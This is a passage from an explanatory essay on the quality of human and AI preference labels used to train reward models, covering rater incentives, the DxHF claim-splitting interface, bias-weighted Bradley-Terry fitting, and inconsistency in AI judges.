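A bonus for answering hidden test questions correctly gives raters a reason to look only for the kinds of fault those questions cover. Suppose all the hidden questions ask whether a reply helps someone commit a crime, which takes ten seconds to see. A rater who checks only for that will earn the bonus, and spending ten minutes checking a drug dose would add nothing to it. Choosing the questions on which a reward model is most certain could make this worse. If the raters who labelled its training data missed wrong doses, the model will be either unsure about doses or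 confidently wrong. A developer could have experts plant wrong doses in the test, but raters would then have a reason to check doses and not, say, legal deadlines. Liu and colleagues measured only how accurately people labelled the other comparisons, so the effect on a trained chatbot remains unknown.

### Breaking long answers into claims

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DxHF*, tried to make it easier to compare answers. Their interface uses GPT-4 to split two long answers into short claims. For instance, a sentence about an actor who has also written and directed two short films becomes separate claims about acting, writing and directing. The interface lists the claims from each answer, draws lines between those that cover the same point, and uses paler text for claims that seem less relevant to the user's question. Raters can still read the original answers.

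In the main test, 160 people made five comparisons with this interface and five with an ordinary one. Shi and colleagues counted a choice as correct if it matched the preference recorded in a public dataset from Anthropic. Accuracy was 66.3 percent with the claims and 61.6 percent without them (p = 0.03). Among the 138 people who were less than fully confident in some of their choices, the gain was larger, at 6.4 percentage points.

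Comparisons took 18 seconds longer on average with the interface. People may have spent some of that time learning a new tool, but the extra reading could also explain the improvement. In *Attention and Social Learning* (2026), spending ten more seconds on a different task was associated with a 3.2 percentage point increase in accuracy. At that rate, 18 seconds would add 5.8 points, more than the whole gain from the interface. A fairer test would make people spend the same time on the ordinary version.

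The extra time may still be worth paying for. By the same rough calculation as for higher pay, labels at 66.3 percent accuracy carry about twice as much information as labels at 61.6 percent. A developer would therefore get more information for the same money whenever an ordinary comparison takes more than about 17 seconds. The calculation assumes that the recorded preferences are right, but those came from other crowdworkers who had read the answers in the usual way.

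Shi and colleagues left out topics that required specialist knowledge, as well as pairs of answers with very different lengths, so the results don't show whether the interface would help a layperson notice a wrong dose or resist a preference for longer answers. A false claim should be easier to see on its own line, but the rater still has to know it is false, and GPT-4 might show it in pale text. The interface is also poorly suited to judging tone or coherence. One participant warned that it could lead people to analyse the parts without reading the whole.

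Raters might not choose the tool when it would help them. In *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023) asked people how much they would pay to make a task easier. People offered more when accuracy earned more, but the increase was smaller than it would have been if they had judged their own attention correctly, and experience didn't necessarily correct this. In DxHF, raters open the list of claims with a button, so some may skip it on the comparisons where they need it most. Shi and colleagues also measured the labels and did not train a model on them.

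### Giving suspect labels less weight

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* leaves the raters alone and changes how the reward model learns from them. An AI judge reads each comparison and estimates the probability D that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The method then gives that label its own value of β:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

Here θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a label with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and a label with D = 0.9 gets 0.02.

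Suppose three raters choose a biased answer and one chooses the right answer. An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, with β at 1 for everyone, scores the biased answer 1.1 higher. Lowering β equally for all four raters would not change the order. But if the judge suspects the biased choices and assigns them a β of 0.1, and assigns the right choice a β of 0.9, the fit scores the right answer about 1.7 higher.

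Votes alone can't show which labels should get a low β, so that information has to come from the judge. The method assumes that people have a true preference which the bias hides, and that the judge can tell when this has happened.

The test used questions written to provoke 29 kinds of bias. In a well-known example, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many choose the second, which cannot be more likely than the first. The researchers simulated the raters' labels so that three out of four favoured the biased answer, trained a reward model on them, and then used it to train a small language model. That model gave the right answer 67.6 percent of the time, compared with about 1.8 percent when every label had the same β and 42.4 percent without any of this training.

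This experiment did measure the behaviour of a trained model, but the model was trained on simulated mistakes, not real people's. The gain depended heavily on how well the judge recognised each kind of bias. Accuracy rose by more than 80 points for the 21 kinds that the judge recognised more than 85 percent of the time, but by at most 1 point for the four that it recognised less than 55 percent of the time. A harder comparison would have been with a model trained on the judge's own choices, ignoring the simulated raters, since most of their labels were wrong.

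Lowering β, like filtering edits, can't add feedback that no rater gave. If every rater overlooked a wrong dose, for example, the data will contain no vote for the right one.

### Letting an AI judge

Some raters already use AI judges without telling the developer. In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that between a third and almost half of the Mechanical Turk workers on a summarising task had used a language model. Raters who only compare two answers may have less reason to use one, because comparing is faster than writing. When they do use one, the developer pays human rates for an AI's opinion without knowing which AI gave it. Hidden test questions might not expose these raters, because a chatbot should easily answer questions that a reward model is certain about.

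Developers also use AI judges openly. UltraFeedback, a dataset with 64,000 prompts, pairs the answer that GPT-4 rated highest with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. Liu and colleagues include it among their six "human preference" datasets, although they describe it as rated by GPT-4. AI labels are far cheaper than human ones, and an AI judge doesn't get tired or avoid typing. It may also correctly rate an answer about a drug dose when a layperson would have to look the dose up.

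An AI can pick up human shortcuts from the text and preferences it learns from, even though it has no need to save time. *Old Experience Helps* (Li, 2025) tested language models with methods that survey researchers use to catch satisficing. Three sizes of Llama model classified 816 biomedical papers as offering a new finding, a technical advance or an interesting hypothesis. When Li changed the order of the options or asked what a paper's main contribution was not, between 5 and 25 percent of the labels changed. Larger models were more consistent, so today's best models may do better still.

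Overall accuracy can hide this problem. Experts had classed 79 percent of the papers as new findings, so a model that always gave that answer would be right 79 percent of the time. In the rarer categories, about half of the labels that matched the experts' were unreliable under Li's tests. A person who behaved this way might be saving effort, and a bonus could help. For an AI judge, the developer would do better to vary the order of the options and see which labels stay the same.

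Asking the same AI judge repeatedly also does less good than asking several people. If five raters are each right 70 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right 84 percent of the time. An AI judge that is right 80 percent of the time and always makes the same mistakes will still be right only 80 percent of the time after being asked five times. An AI judge also cannot determine how formal a particular user wants an email to be unless the user gives some sign of it.

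Li suggests using the unstable labels to decide which cases an expert should check. That would save the expert from reading all 816 papers, but it would miss any mistake the model makes consistently. Li tested only the labels, not a chatbot trained on them.
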